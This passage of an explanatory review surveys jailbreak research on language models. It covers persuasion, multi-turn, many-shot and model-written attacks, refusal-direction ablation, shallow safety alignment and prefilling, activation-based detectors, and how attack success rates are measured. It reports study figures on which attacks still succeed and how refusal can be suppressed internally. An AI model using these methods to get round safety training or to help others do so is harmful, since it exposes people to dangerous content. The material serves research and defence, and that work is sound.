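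Developers can close a particular gap by adding examples of it to the training data. In Luo and Han's tests, the multilingual attack succeeded on 95% of requests to GPT-3.5 and on none to GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. But attackers can keep inventing disguises. With the most effective disguised task, the success rates were 98% for GPT-4o and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 8% and 6% for the undisguised requests.

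Models can also become vulnerable to more attacks as they gain new abilities. In 2023 GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, and Wei and colleagues guessed that GPT-5 might be able to. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes such attacks, which use ciphers that only models with strong reasoning can decode.

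### Persuasion

Some jailbreaks use only the kinds of appeal that work on people, with no disguise or special instructions. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) report the largest controlled test of these appeals, run at the Wharton School. They asked GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on, how to synthesise six regulated substances. For each of seven principles of persuasion, they wrote one prompt that used it and a matched control that did not. They ran every combination of model, substance and prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. A language model graded compliance, and its grades agreed well with those of two human raters.

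| Principle | What the persuasive prompt adds | Control | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The request comes from a famous expert | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model first answers an easier, related request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has done the model a favour | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | Others commonly ask the same thing | 57% | 76% |
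| Unity | A family tie | 23% | 45% |

Overall, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of model and persuasion principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19.

These figures are a poor measure of how safe the models are, because the researchers deliberately chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. They did so because persuasion can't show an effect on a request that always gets the same answer. Judging by the published examples, the control for commitment was just the bare question, and the models complied with it 47% of the time. The persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity all got lower compliance than that. Setting the question in a short scene with a stranger apparently lowered compliance, and replacing the stranger with a sister brought it most of the way back.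 So the experiment is good evidence that irrelevant social details change how often a model refuses, but weaker evidence that an attacker gains much by adding them.

Meincke and colleagues say they do not know why persuasion works. Their best guess is that models learn the pattern from human writing, in which people defer to experts and do favours for relatives, and that human raters then reinforce it by rewarding agreeable answers. This explanation is close to competing objectives, although Wei and colleagues had explicit instructions in mind rather than appeals to family ties.

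The team's preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), tested only GPT-4o mini. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1% over 28,000 conversations. The 2026 study covers newer models from three companies, but only their smaller, cheaper ones.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested larger models. An attacker model rewrote each of 7,826 harmful requests once in a persuasive form, and an attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models classified the answer as harmful. The rewrites succeeded on 3.0% of requests for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 7.6% for its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may account for part of the rise. Still, the 0.4% rate suggests that training can make a model very resistant to a single persuasive request, even if the underlying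 conflict between objectives remains.

### Gradual escalation

An attacker can also approach the forbidden topic over several messages. A customer might ask the bookshop assistant which characters had an alibi, then who inherited the money, then which of the two remaining suspects owned the gloves. Each question is a small step from the last, and the assistant's earlier answers make the next question look routine.

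*Speak Out of Turn* (2024) attributes the success of multi-turn attacks to two weaknesses. Being helpful includes following a user's lead from one message to the next, which competes with refusing. Developers had also done safety training mostly on short exchanges about a single topic, so it covered long conversations poorly.

The commitment test at Wharton tested a single step of this kind under controlled conditions, and it produced the largest increase of the seven principles, from 47% to 83%. Other recent results suggest that a long approach is often unnecessary. *ADVERSA* (2026) ran five multi-turn conversations with each of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four of the 15 succeeded, three of them in the first round. Only the attack on GPT-5.2 recovered from a refusal by changing its approach.

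*PsychJail* (2026), which trained a model to persuade four others over up to five turns, found that the median success came on the first turn. However, the training rewarded early success, which gave the attacker an incentive to try immediately. Neither study shows that slow escalation fails, but both show that success in a multi-turn test is not necessarily due to the extra turns. Researchers who want to attribute success to escalation need to report when each success occurred.

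### Long runs of example dialogues

Many-shot jailbreaking puts a long series of invented dialogues, in which an assistant answers harmful questions, into one prompt before the attacker's real question. In tests on Claude 2.0, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that five such dialogues never worked, while 256 worked consistently.

Many-shot jailbreaking would barely have been possible at the start of 2023, when the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) was about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. Within about a year, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), some models could take in a million tokens or more. The longest prompts in the paper's tests of harmful requests were nearly 70,000 tokens, and the rate of harmful answers was still rising at that length.

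Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples follows a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid n\text{ examples})\big]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

- The left side is the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer, so it falls as the attack gets stronger.
- $n$ is the number of example dialogues.
- $C$ sets how well the model resists when there are few examples.
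- $\alpha$ sets how quickly each further example wears that resistance down.
- $K$ is a floor. If it is above zero, some resistance remains however long the prompt becomes.

This example uses invented numbers to show why the distinction between $C$ and $\alpha$ matters. In it, $K=0$ and the original model has $C=8$ and $\alpha=0.5$. The table gives the typical probability of a harmful answer for this model and for two versions with additional safety training.

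| Examples | Original model | Training doubles $C$ | Training halves $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 13.5% |
| 4,096 | 88% | 78% | 37% |

Doubling $C$ looks very effective in a test with one example, but an attacker can cancel this out by writing four times as many examples. Halving $\alpha$ helps much more than doubling $C$ against long prompts, though it has no effect on a prompt with one example.

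Real safety training behaved like the middle column. Anil and colleagues tried fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, each with and without many-shot attacks in the training data. Every version raised $C$ and left $\alpha$ almost unchanged. This is evidence against mismatched generalisation as the whole explanation, because some of the training covered the attack, although with at most ten examples per prompt. Competing objectives is a better fit, because a language model's basic function is to continue the pattern in its prompt, and a long enough pattern of compliance outweighs the training to refuse.

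The same kind of power law describes how models learn harmless tasks from examples in a prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from examples and so had a higher $\alpha$, which made them easier to attack this way. It may therefore be difficult to remove the weakness without damaging in-context learning, which is useful. Adding warnings before and after the user's text reduced one attack's success rate from 61% to 2%, but Anil and colleagues had not measured how the warnings affected the model's usefulness. They also note that the basic attack needs programming access to the model, since ordinary chat sites don't let a user insert invented past turns.

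*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) treats the examples as Bayesian evidence. The model behaves as if it were estimating whether it is in a safe or a harmful setting, and safety training gives it a strong prior belief in the safe one. Suppose the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of safe behaviour and each example halves them. Ten examples would then bring the odds to about even. Examples that resemble each other add less because they repeat the same evidence. This fits a result of Anil and colleagues, who could not elicit deceptive content with examples of discrimination alone but succeeded with examples from many other topics, so an attacker does not need examples of the content they want.

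Later tests only partly confirm the scaling. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B. *PANDAS* (2025) tested several models of about that size, including Llama 3.1 8B, and found that more examples did not consistently raise the success rate. It suggests that small models make poor use of long prompts, or that developers have since trained against attacks of a particular length. The two results may be compatible, because the first paper measures the probability of a harmful answer, which can rise steadily for some time without much change in the second paper's measure, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful.

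### Models that write the attacks

By 2023 attackers could use a language model to help write jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 pick out the sensitive phrases in a request, then disguised those phrases. The resulting attack worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 59% of requests to Claude.

Later methods automate the whole process. One language model, the attacker, receives a goal and writes a prompt. The target model replies, and a scoring program or model rates how close the reply comes to the goal. The attacker then uses the reply and the score to write a new prompt, and the cycle repeats. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) works this way. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) tries several rewrites at each step and drops the weak ones.

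This is a search, like GCG, but an attacker model needs only the target's replies and can change the whole argument of a message. Its output is also fluent enough to pass a perplexity filter. Other programs automatically mutate jailbreaks that people wrote. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites one whose prompts together succeeded on 93% of requests to GPT-3.5 and also worked on other models. Such prompts are hard to classify as hand-written or optimised, since a person supplied the idea and a search chose the wording.

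In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models (models that work through a problem in text before answering) written instructions to jailbreak nine other models in ten-turn conversations, with no further help. The attacking models tried to get answers to 70 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if the answer received the highest harm score, reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. When the researchers put the same requests directly to the target models, no target model reached that score on more than about 4% of them.

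The paper's overall success rate is 97.14%, but this counts a request as successful if any attacker got it past any target. The rates for individual targets ranged from 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 obtained the highest score against at least one target on 90% of requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on 13%, because it often revealed its plan to the target or began defending against the jailbreak instead of attempting it. The attackers used flattery or tried to build rapport in 85% of cases and claimed an educational or research purpose in 69%. People were already using these tactics, and the attackers added few ideas that weren't in their instructions.

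An attacker model doesn't have to be large. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later updates, describes attackers with only a billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning, that succeeded against much larger targets.

### What still works, and does reasoning help?

Fixed tricks, such as encodings, ciphers, split words and a stock persona, have mostly stopped working on the newest models with available figures. Franco made about 47,000 attempts with such tricks on each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and the judges confirmed 80 successes on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5, less than 0.2% of attempts on each model. Attacks that rewrote the prompt in response to refusals succeeded on roughly 5% to 9% of requests across Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, usually within one or two rewrites. Developers can train against a known list of tricks,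 but an attacker model can produce a new wording after each refusal.

Robustness to one class of jailbreak is little evidence of robustness to another. Claude Sonnet 4 almost always resisted the persuasive attackers in Hagendorff and colleagues' study, but the most effective disguised task in Luo and Han's tests jailbroke it on 60% of requests. The two studies used different judges and thresholds, and Luo and Han turned reasoning off, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

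Models that reason before answering may notice more attacks, but the evidence is unclear. In the Wharton study, some reasoning texts did identify flattery as flattery. The effect of persuasion was 16 percentage points, down from 39 in the preliminary study, but the models and requests had also changed, so reasoning may not be the cause. Among Hagendorff and colleagues' targets, the reasoning model o4-mini reached the highest harm score on 34% of requests, and Llama 3.1 70B, which has no reasoning step, did so on 33%.

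A better test varies the amount of reasoning within one model. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) did this with GPT-5-mini and found that more reasoning effort did not reliably make the model more robust, although the paper's attack succeeded most often at the lowest effort setting. Reasoning can even help an attacker, because it allows a target model to decode harder ciphers and an attacker model to plan a conversation several messages ahead.

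## What changes inside the model when a jailbreak succeeds?

The two weaknesses that Wei and colleagues described come from how developers train a model. Researchers can also record what happens inside an open-weight model between the prompt and the answer. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. In the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the list has 5,120 numbers.

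Such a list is a vector, or a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions. If a model handles two groups of prompts differently, their points tend to form separate clusters, and the line from the centre of one cluster to that of the other gives a direction. Each layer works on the previous layer's output, so moving a point along such a direction can change the model's answer.

### The refusal direction

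Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed this step for harmful and harmless requests:

$$r=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}}x(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}}x(t)$$

Here $x(t)$ is the activation for request $t$ at one layer and at a token just before the answer begins, and each set $\mathcal{D}$ contains 128 requests. The researchers calculated $r$ at many layers and positions, then kept the $r$ that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests.

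Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) on harmful requests and (1, 2) on harmless ones. The refusal direction would be the difference between these averages, (4, 0), so only the first number separates the two groups. Removing this direction from an activation of (4.6, 7) would give (0, 7), which preserves whatever the second number encodes. In a real model, the direction combines thousands of numbers.

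A difference between averages shows only a correlation, so Arditi and colleagues intervened on 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the direction from every activation, refusal rates fell and the models wrote unsafe answers. When they added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests, the models began refusing those. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga and wrote that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction hardly changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, so the removal hadn't simply broken them.

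Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but "necessary" looks too strong for Llama 2. With the direction removed, the 7-billion-parameter chat model produced harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 test requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety instructions. The figures for the 70-billion-parameter model were 62.9% and 4.4%. With the system prompt, something other than this direction was evidently still preventing harmful answers.

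The same team tested how an adversarial suffix affects the refusal direction in Qwen 1.8B. Harmful requests produced a strong refusal signal, even with a random suffix added. An optimised suffix reduced the signal to about the level of a harmless request. The team traced part of the drop to eight attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. These heads normally draw on the harmful request, but with the optimised suffix they drew on the suffix instead. The team tested only one suffix on one small model, though the result agrees with Ball and colleagues' findings from their much larger collection.

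Ordinary instructions can shift a model's activations too. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built jailbreaks against seven open models, then reran the same attacks with system prompts that gave the model a personality, such as a conscientious one. One attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58% on Llama-2-7B, and one fell from 54% to 2% on Llama 3.1 8B. No personality was consistently safer. Where the activations fell along a refusal-related axis strongly predicted which attacks would work, although this is weaker evidence of a cause than changing the activations directly would be.

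### One direction or several?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenged the idea that a single direction controls refusal. They used gradients, rather than averaged activations, to search for directions that stop refusals when removed and cause them when added. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that could be mixed in any positive proportions and still control refusal. These mixtures form a cone, and larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions.

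Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction sometimes weakened a perpendicular one in later layers, so perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. They therefore counted two directions as independent only if removing either left the other's strength unchanged in every layer. Several directions met this stricter test. Each was less effective than the last, but in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together was more effective than removing Arditi and colleagues' direction. A suffix search that also rewarded suppressing one of the independent directions jailbroke the model 36% of the time, so an attacker can affect that direction through text alone.

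Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a question is incomplete or asks for something they cannot do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. The typical similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 had much the same effect on how often a model refused, for both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction instead changed the form of the refusal, such as whether the model stated a policy or asked for more information. With the safety direction removed, models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories.

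These results are compatible. Many directions can trigger refusal, and pushing hard along any of them has a similar overall effect, which would explain why one direction seemed to be enough in 2024. (The first demonstration also used only English, as the multilingual safety study *Minionese* (2026) points out.) A jailbreak may therefore suppress one refusal mechanism and leave traces of others. But the number of refusal directions doesn't show whether a jailbroken model still "recognises" a harmful request, because a direction can cause refusal without representing harm.

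### Does the harm signal survive a jailbreak?

Arditi and colleagues left open what their direction represents, and noted that it might be harm or danger. If so, a successful jailbreak would cause the rest of the model to process the request as harmless. If the direction represents only refusal, the activations could still represent the request as harmful while the model answers it.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence for the second possibility in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last of the markers that a chat program inserts before the answer. Harmful requests that a model answered clustered with refused harmful requests at the end of the request, but with answered harmless requests at the last marker. Activations at the end of the request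 thus seem to encode mainly whether the request is harmful, and those at the last marker whether the model will refuse. Leaving out the markers lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 58.9%.

A further test separated the harmfulness signal from the refusal signal. The model received a request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though the same direction makes models refuse harmless requests in ordinary use. So the refusal direction can produce a refusal without changing how the model classifies the request.

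Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to classify harmful requests that a model had failed to refuse. A request was classified as harmful if its activations were, on average across the layers, more similar to the centre of the harmful group than to the centre of the harmless group. The table gives the share of these requests that were still classified as harmful.

| How the harmful request got through | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
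|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Jailbreak template | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasive rewrite | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| No attack, the model simply answered | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

After a suffix attack, a researcher could nearly always still tell from these models' activations that the request was harmful. After persuasion, the activations often indicated that it was harmless. This may be because a suffix leaves the original request intact, while a persuasive rewrite changes its wording. The last row shows that Llama 3 and Qwen2 answered many harmful requests that their activations had never marked as harmful.

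The harm signal also hardly changed when Zhao and colleagues trained models on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, even though the models began to answer new harmful requests.

The refusal signal appeared in early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers of Llama 2. This may help explain why Najmuldeen and Mousavi's GCG suffixes rarely worked when Llama 3 answered from layer 15, but still worked on Llama 2 at that layer. Their success rates on Llama 2 were 36% and 46% on the two sets of requests, perhaps because it was answering before a strong refusal signal had formed. This is a guess, because the study did not measure the signal.

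### Safety training that affects only the first few tokens

A jailbreak often leaves the harm signal intact, yet the model can still continue a harmful answer once it has started one. This may be because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply and has little effect on the rest, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

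They measured this by comparing Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained chat versions. They took 330 harmful requests, had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers, and calculated how much the two versions of each model disagreed about every next token:

$$D_k=\sum_{v}p_{\text{chat}}(v\mid q,a_{<k})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v\mid q,a_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v\mid q,a_{<k})}$$

Here $q$ is the request, $a_{<k}$ is the part of the harmful answer before position $k$, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities.

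Suppose the next token must either begin a refusal or continue an answer. At the start of the response, the base model gives refusal a 20% probability and the chat model gives it 99%, so the divergence between them is 1.54. Some way into a harmful answer, the probabilities of refusal are 25% and 30%, and the divergence is only 0.006. These numbers are invented, but Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in both real pairs of models, with a large divergence over the first few tokens and a much smaller one afterwards.

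Starting a model's replies with a refusal is enough to make it look safe. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its replies with one of five common refusal phrases, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training could make it look safe by teaching it little more than how to begin one.

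The usual training methods give a model no reason to learn more. People who write example answers don't write one that begins with harmful instructions and then breaks off to refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once these nearly always begin with a refusal, training almost never encounters a harmful opening that it could penalise. In terms of probability, a harmful answer $h$ with first token $h_1$ has

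$$p(h\mid q)=p(h_1\mid q)\times p(h_{>1}\mid q,h_1)$$

Safety training can make a harmful response very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. If an attacker then gets that token into the response, the model is almost as likely to continue with the rest as it was before safety training.

This explains why several attacks work. GCG and some hand-written jailbreaks try to make the model start its reply by complying. Some interfaces let a user write the start of the reply, which is called prefilling. Repeated sampling can also occasionally produce an opening that isn't a refusal.

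Qi and colleagues tested their explanation by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on replies that start with part of a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. They used 256 such examples, along with harmless instructions to preserve the model's usefulness. GPT-4 judged whether each attack had produced a harmful answer.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
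| GCG, same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, requests from the original GCG study | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, same 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The retrained model was nearly as useful as before, with judges preferring its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The training almost completely stopped prefilling, the attack it most resembled, from working, but GCG still worked on nearly one request in five. Shallow training therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of why suffixes work.

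In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues protected the opening tokens instead. Further training on harmful examples raised the success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they penalised changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens most heavily, the same training raised it only to 4.6%.

Later work supports the link between depth and robustness. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with direct preference optimisation, a standard form of preference training. Averaged over three models, the staged method suppressed harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100 of a reply, and the models also resisted prefilling better. However, the paper tests deeper training in general, not Qi and colleagues' recipe.

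*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the markers that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers and read the activations there. The harm signal at these markers became clearer the further the answer had gone, and it was much weaker at the answer's own tokens. A shallowly trained model thus seems to have the information it needs to stop, but its training has not taught it to use that information partway through an answer.

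### Do jailbreaks exploit real features?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives an influential explanation of why adversarial examples exist for images. It claims that classifiers rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. People can't make sense of these patterns, so an altered picture of a dog still looks like a dog to them, while the classifier finds good statistical evidence of a cat.

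Two experiments support the claim. In one, the researchers trained new networks only on adversarial images, each paired with the wrong label that the attack had aimed for. The labels look wrong to a person, but the networks still classified ordinary photographs well, so the alterations must have contained real information about the labels. In the other, they removed non-robust features from the training images, and the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study of these results, argues that attacks transfer between separately trained models because the models learn the same useful features from similar data.

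The account doesn't cover every adversarial image. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes images that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. There is no obvious reason for these bugs to transfer to other models.

Optimised suffixes fit this mixed account fairly well. They are mostly unintelligible, and they transfer best between models with similar representations, as features learned from shared data should. Meade and colleagues built suffixes on one version of Llama 2 that did not transfer to another, and these look more like bugs. The account is plausible for suffixes but unproven, because the transfer studies did not repeat the key experiment. For text, that might mean training a new model on suffixes and checking whether it learns anything true about ordinary prompts.

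This explanation fits readable jailbreaks less well, since anyone can see how a fictional frame or an appeal to authority works. But it still applies in part, because an agreeable opening does predict a helpful answer in ordinary text. A model is right to learn this pattern, which becomes a weakness only because an attacker can supply the opening.

### Detecting jailbreaks from activations

If a model's activations often mark a request as harmful even when the model answers it, a detector could read them and block the request. Google's researchers have built such monitors for Gemini. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the harm signal caught 41.6% to 75% of successful persuasion attacks, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify harmful text, caught at most 17.8%.

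A detector also has to work on attacks that its designers haven't seen. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, present a method, MTK, that uses no jailbreaks in training. It compares each new prompt with a bank of known harmless and harmful prompts. At every layer, it ranks the bank by closeness to the new prompt and takes the average rank of the $k$ nearest harmless entries:

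$$r_\ell=\frac{k+1}{2}+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}m_j$$

where $m_j$ is the number of harmful entries that are closer than the $j$-th harmless one. With $k=3$ and no harmful entries in the way, the average rank is 2. If 2, 5 and 8 harmful entries come before the three harmless ones, it is 7. A harmless prompt should keep a low rank throughout. According to Zhang and colleagues, a jailbreak starts out among harmful prompts and moves towards harmless ones in later layers, and MTK flags prompts whose sequence of ranks looks unlike that of harmless prompts.

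MTK was tested on four models against ten kinds of attack. The harmless prompts came from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, and OR-Bench, whose prompts sound dangerous but are not. On Llama-2-7B, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of the ordinary harmless prompts and 2% of the dangerous-sounding ones. On Vicuna, it still caught 85% of jailbreaks when the attacker knew about the detector and tried to evade it. HiddenDetect, an earlier activation-based detector, caught almost nothing under such an attack.

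*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) reports a different test of generalisation, for a detector named FrameShield. The researchers calibrated it on some harmful goals and tested it on jailbreaks with other goals. In most cases it did nearly as well on the new goals. That is encouraging, but generalising to new goals is easier than generalising to new kinds of attack.

MTK did less well in an independent study. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested it and three other detectors that read a model's internal signals, using four models and 12 families of jailbreak. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of Dolly prompts, then applied it to harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these, depending on the model. A much simpler linear classifier trained on the same bank of prompts flagged 19.8% on Llama-2-7B.

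Setting the threshold on real users' prompts reduced false positives, but it also showed that the detectors largely missed some families of attack. The usual summary score, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so it can be high even when most attacks of one family fall below the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues also changed the bank of example prompts and found that improving coverage of one family could worsen coverage of others. A detector that needs no jailbreaks for training can therefore still depend heavily on which examples its designers choose.

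It is also unclear what these detectors pick up. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that harmless prompts and jailbreaks formed separate clusters in the activations of chat models, base models without safety training, and models whose refusals had been removed. The separation doesn't depend on a working refusal mechanism, which helps a defender when the model fails to refuse. But it may partly reflect length, style or topic. Real users' prompts differ in these ways from curated instruction datasets, which would explain why so many of them set off a detector calibrated on Dolly.

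## How is jailbreak success measured, and can the figures be compared?

Most of the percentages in the preceding sections are attack success rates, but they don't all measure the same thing. GCG's 84% on Llama 2 came from a single suffix, while Hagendorff and colleagues' 97.14% counts a success by any attacking model against any target.

The usual definition counts requests, not individual attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) write it as

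$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[J(q_i,y_{it})=1\ \text{for at least one}\ t\le K\big]$$

Here $q_1$ to $q_n$ are the harmful requests, $y_{it}$ is the model's answer to request $i$ on try $t$, and $K$ is the number of tries allowed. The judge $J$ returns 1 for a success, and the bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A request that gets 99 refusals and one harmful answer counts the same as one that the model answers every time.

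A jailbreak's measured success rate depends on the requests, the judge and the number of tries that researchers choose. It also depends on the model's version, its sampling settings (which control how randomly it picks tokens), any standing instructions in its prompt, and which safeguards are switched on. Safeguards alone can determine whether a jailbreak succeeds. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks against the filter that protects Anthropic's stronger models, and the filter blocked most of them nearly every time. Testing the same models without the filter could have given a much higher success rate.

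Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), a Microsoft team, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons ignore such differences. They liken this to testing a new drug by comparing its patients' two-year survival with three-year survival on the old drug.

### How much do extra tries add?

If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is

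$$1-(1-p)^k$$

At 1% per try, this comes to about 63% over 100 tries and 98% over 392.

The 2023 paper that introduced an attack called generation exploitation reported that it worked on 89% of requests to Llama-2-13B-Chat, while GCG worked on 31%. Generation exploitation leaves the request unchanged and samples answers under many different settings, so it had 392 chances to succeed on each request, compared with one for GCG.

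Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 requests. A single answer was harmful about 20% of the time under nearly all settings. However, the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. More randomness made a harmful answer less likely for many requests, but for others it raised the chance slightly above zero, which is often enough to produce a harmful answer in 49 tries.

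The average success rate for single tries doesn't determine the rate for many tries. Suppose two models each give harmful answers on 1% of single tries. The first has a 1% chance on every request, while the second has a 50% chance on one request in 50 and no chance on the others. After 100 independent tries at each request, an attacker has succeeded on about 63% of requests to the first model and 2% of requests to the second. Calculating the many-try rate from the average alone, as if all requests were equally hard, gives an upper limit, and the true rate is lower if some requests are harder than others.

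Repeated tries often aren't independent. In attacks such as PAIR, an attacker model revises its prompt after each refusal, so later prompts may be better than the first. A refusal that stays in the conversation may make the next refusal more likely. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so repeating a prompt normally produces the same answer, and 100 tries are no more likely to succeed than one.

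A fair test of a jailbreak gives the plain request as many tries as the jailbreak. Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreaks, giving each about 50 tries per request, but they tried the plain request only once. The best jailbreak reached 88% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times at a high temperature, they got 83%. They used a slightly different judge, so the five-point gap is uncertain, but most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60%.

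### Best, average or any variant?

Most attacks have adjustable settings, and papers often report only the result from the best setting. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested 36 variants of one attack on the same 100 requests. The attack teaches a model a made-up code and then sends the request in that code.

| Target model | Best variant | Average variant | Requests that at least one variant broke |
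|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

All three columns are legitimate success rates. An attacker who knows the best variant can expect the first, one who picks a variant at random can expect the second, and one who tries every variant can reach the third. Maple and colleagues propose publishing all three, along with the gap between best and average as a share of the best, which is 0.80 for Mistral-7B. The third rate partly reflects extra tries, because running 36 variants gives the attacker 36 chances at each request. To show that the variants break different requests, a study would also have to run the best variant 36 times on each request.

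### Are the requests harmful?

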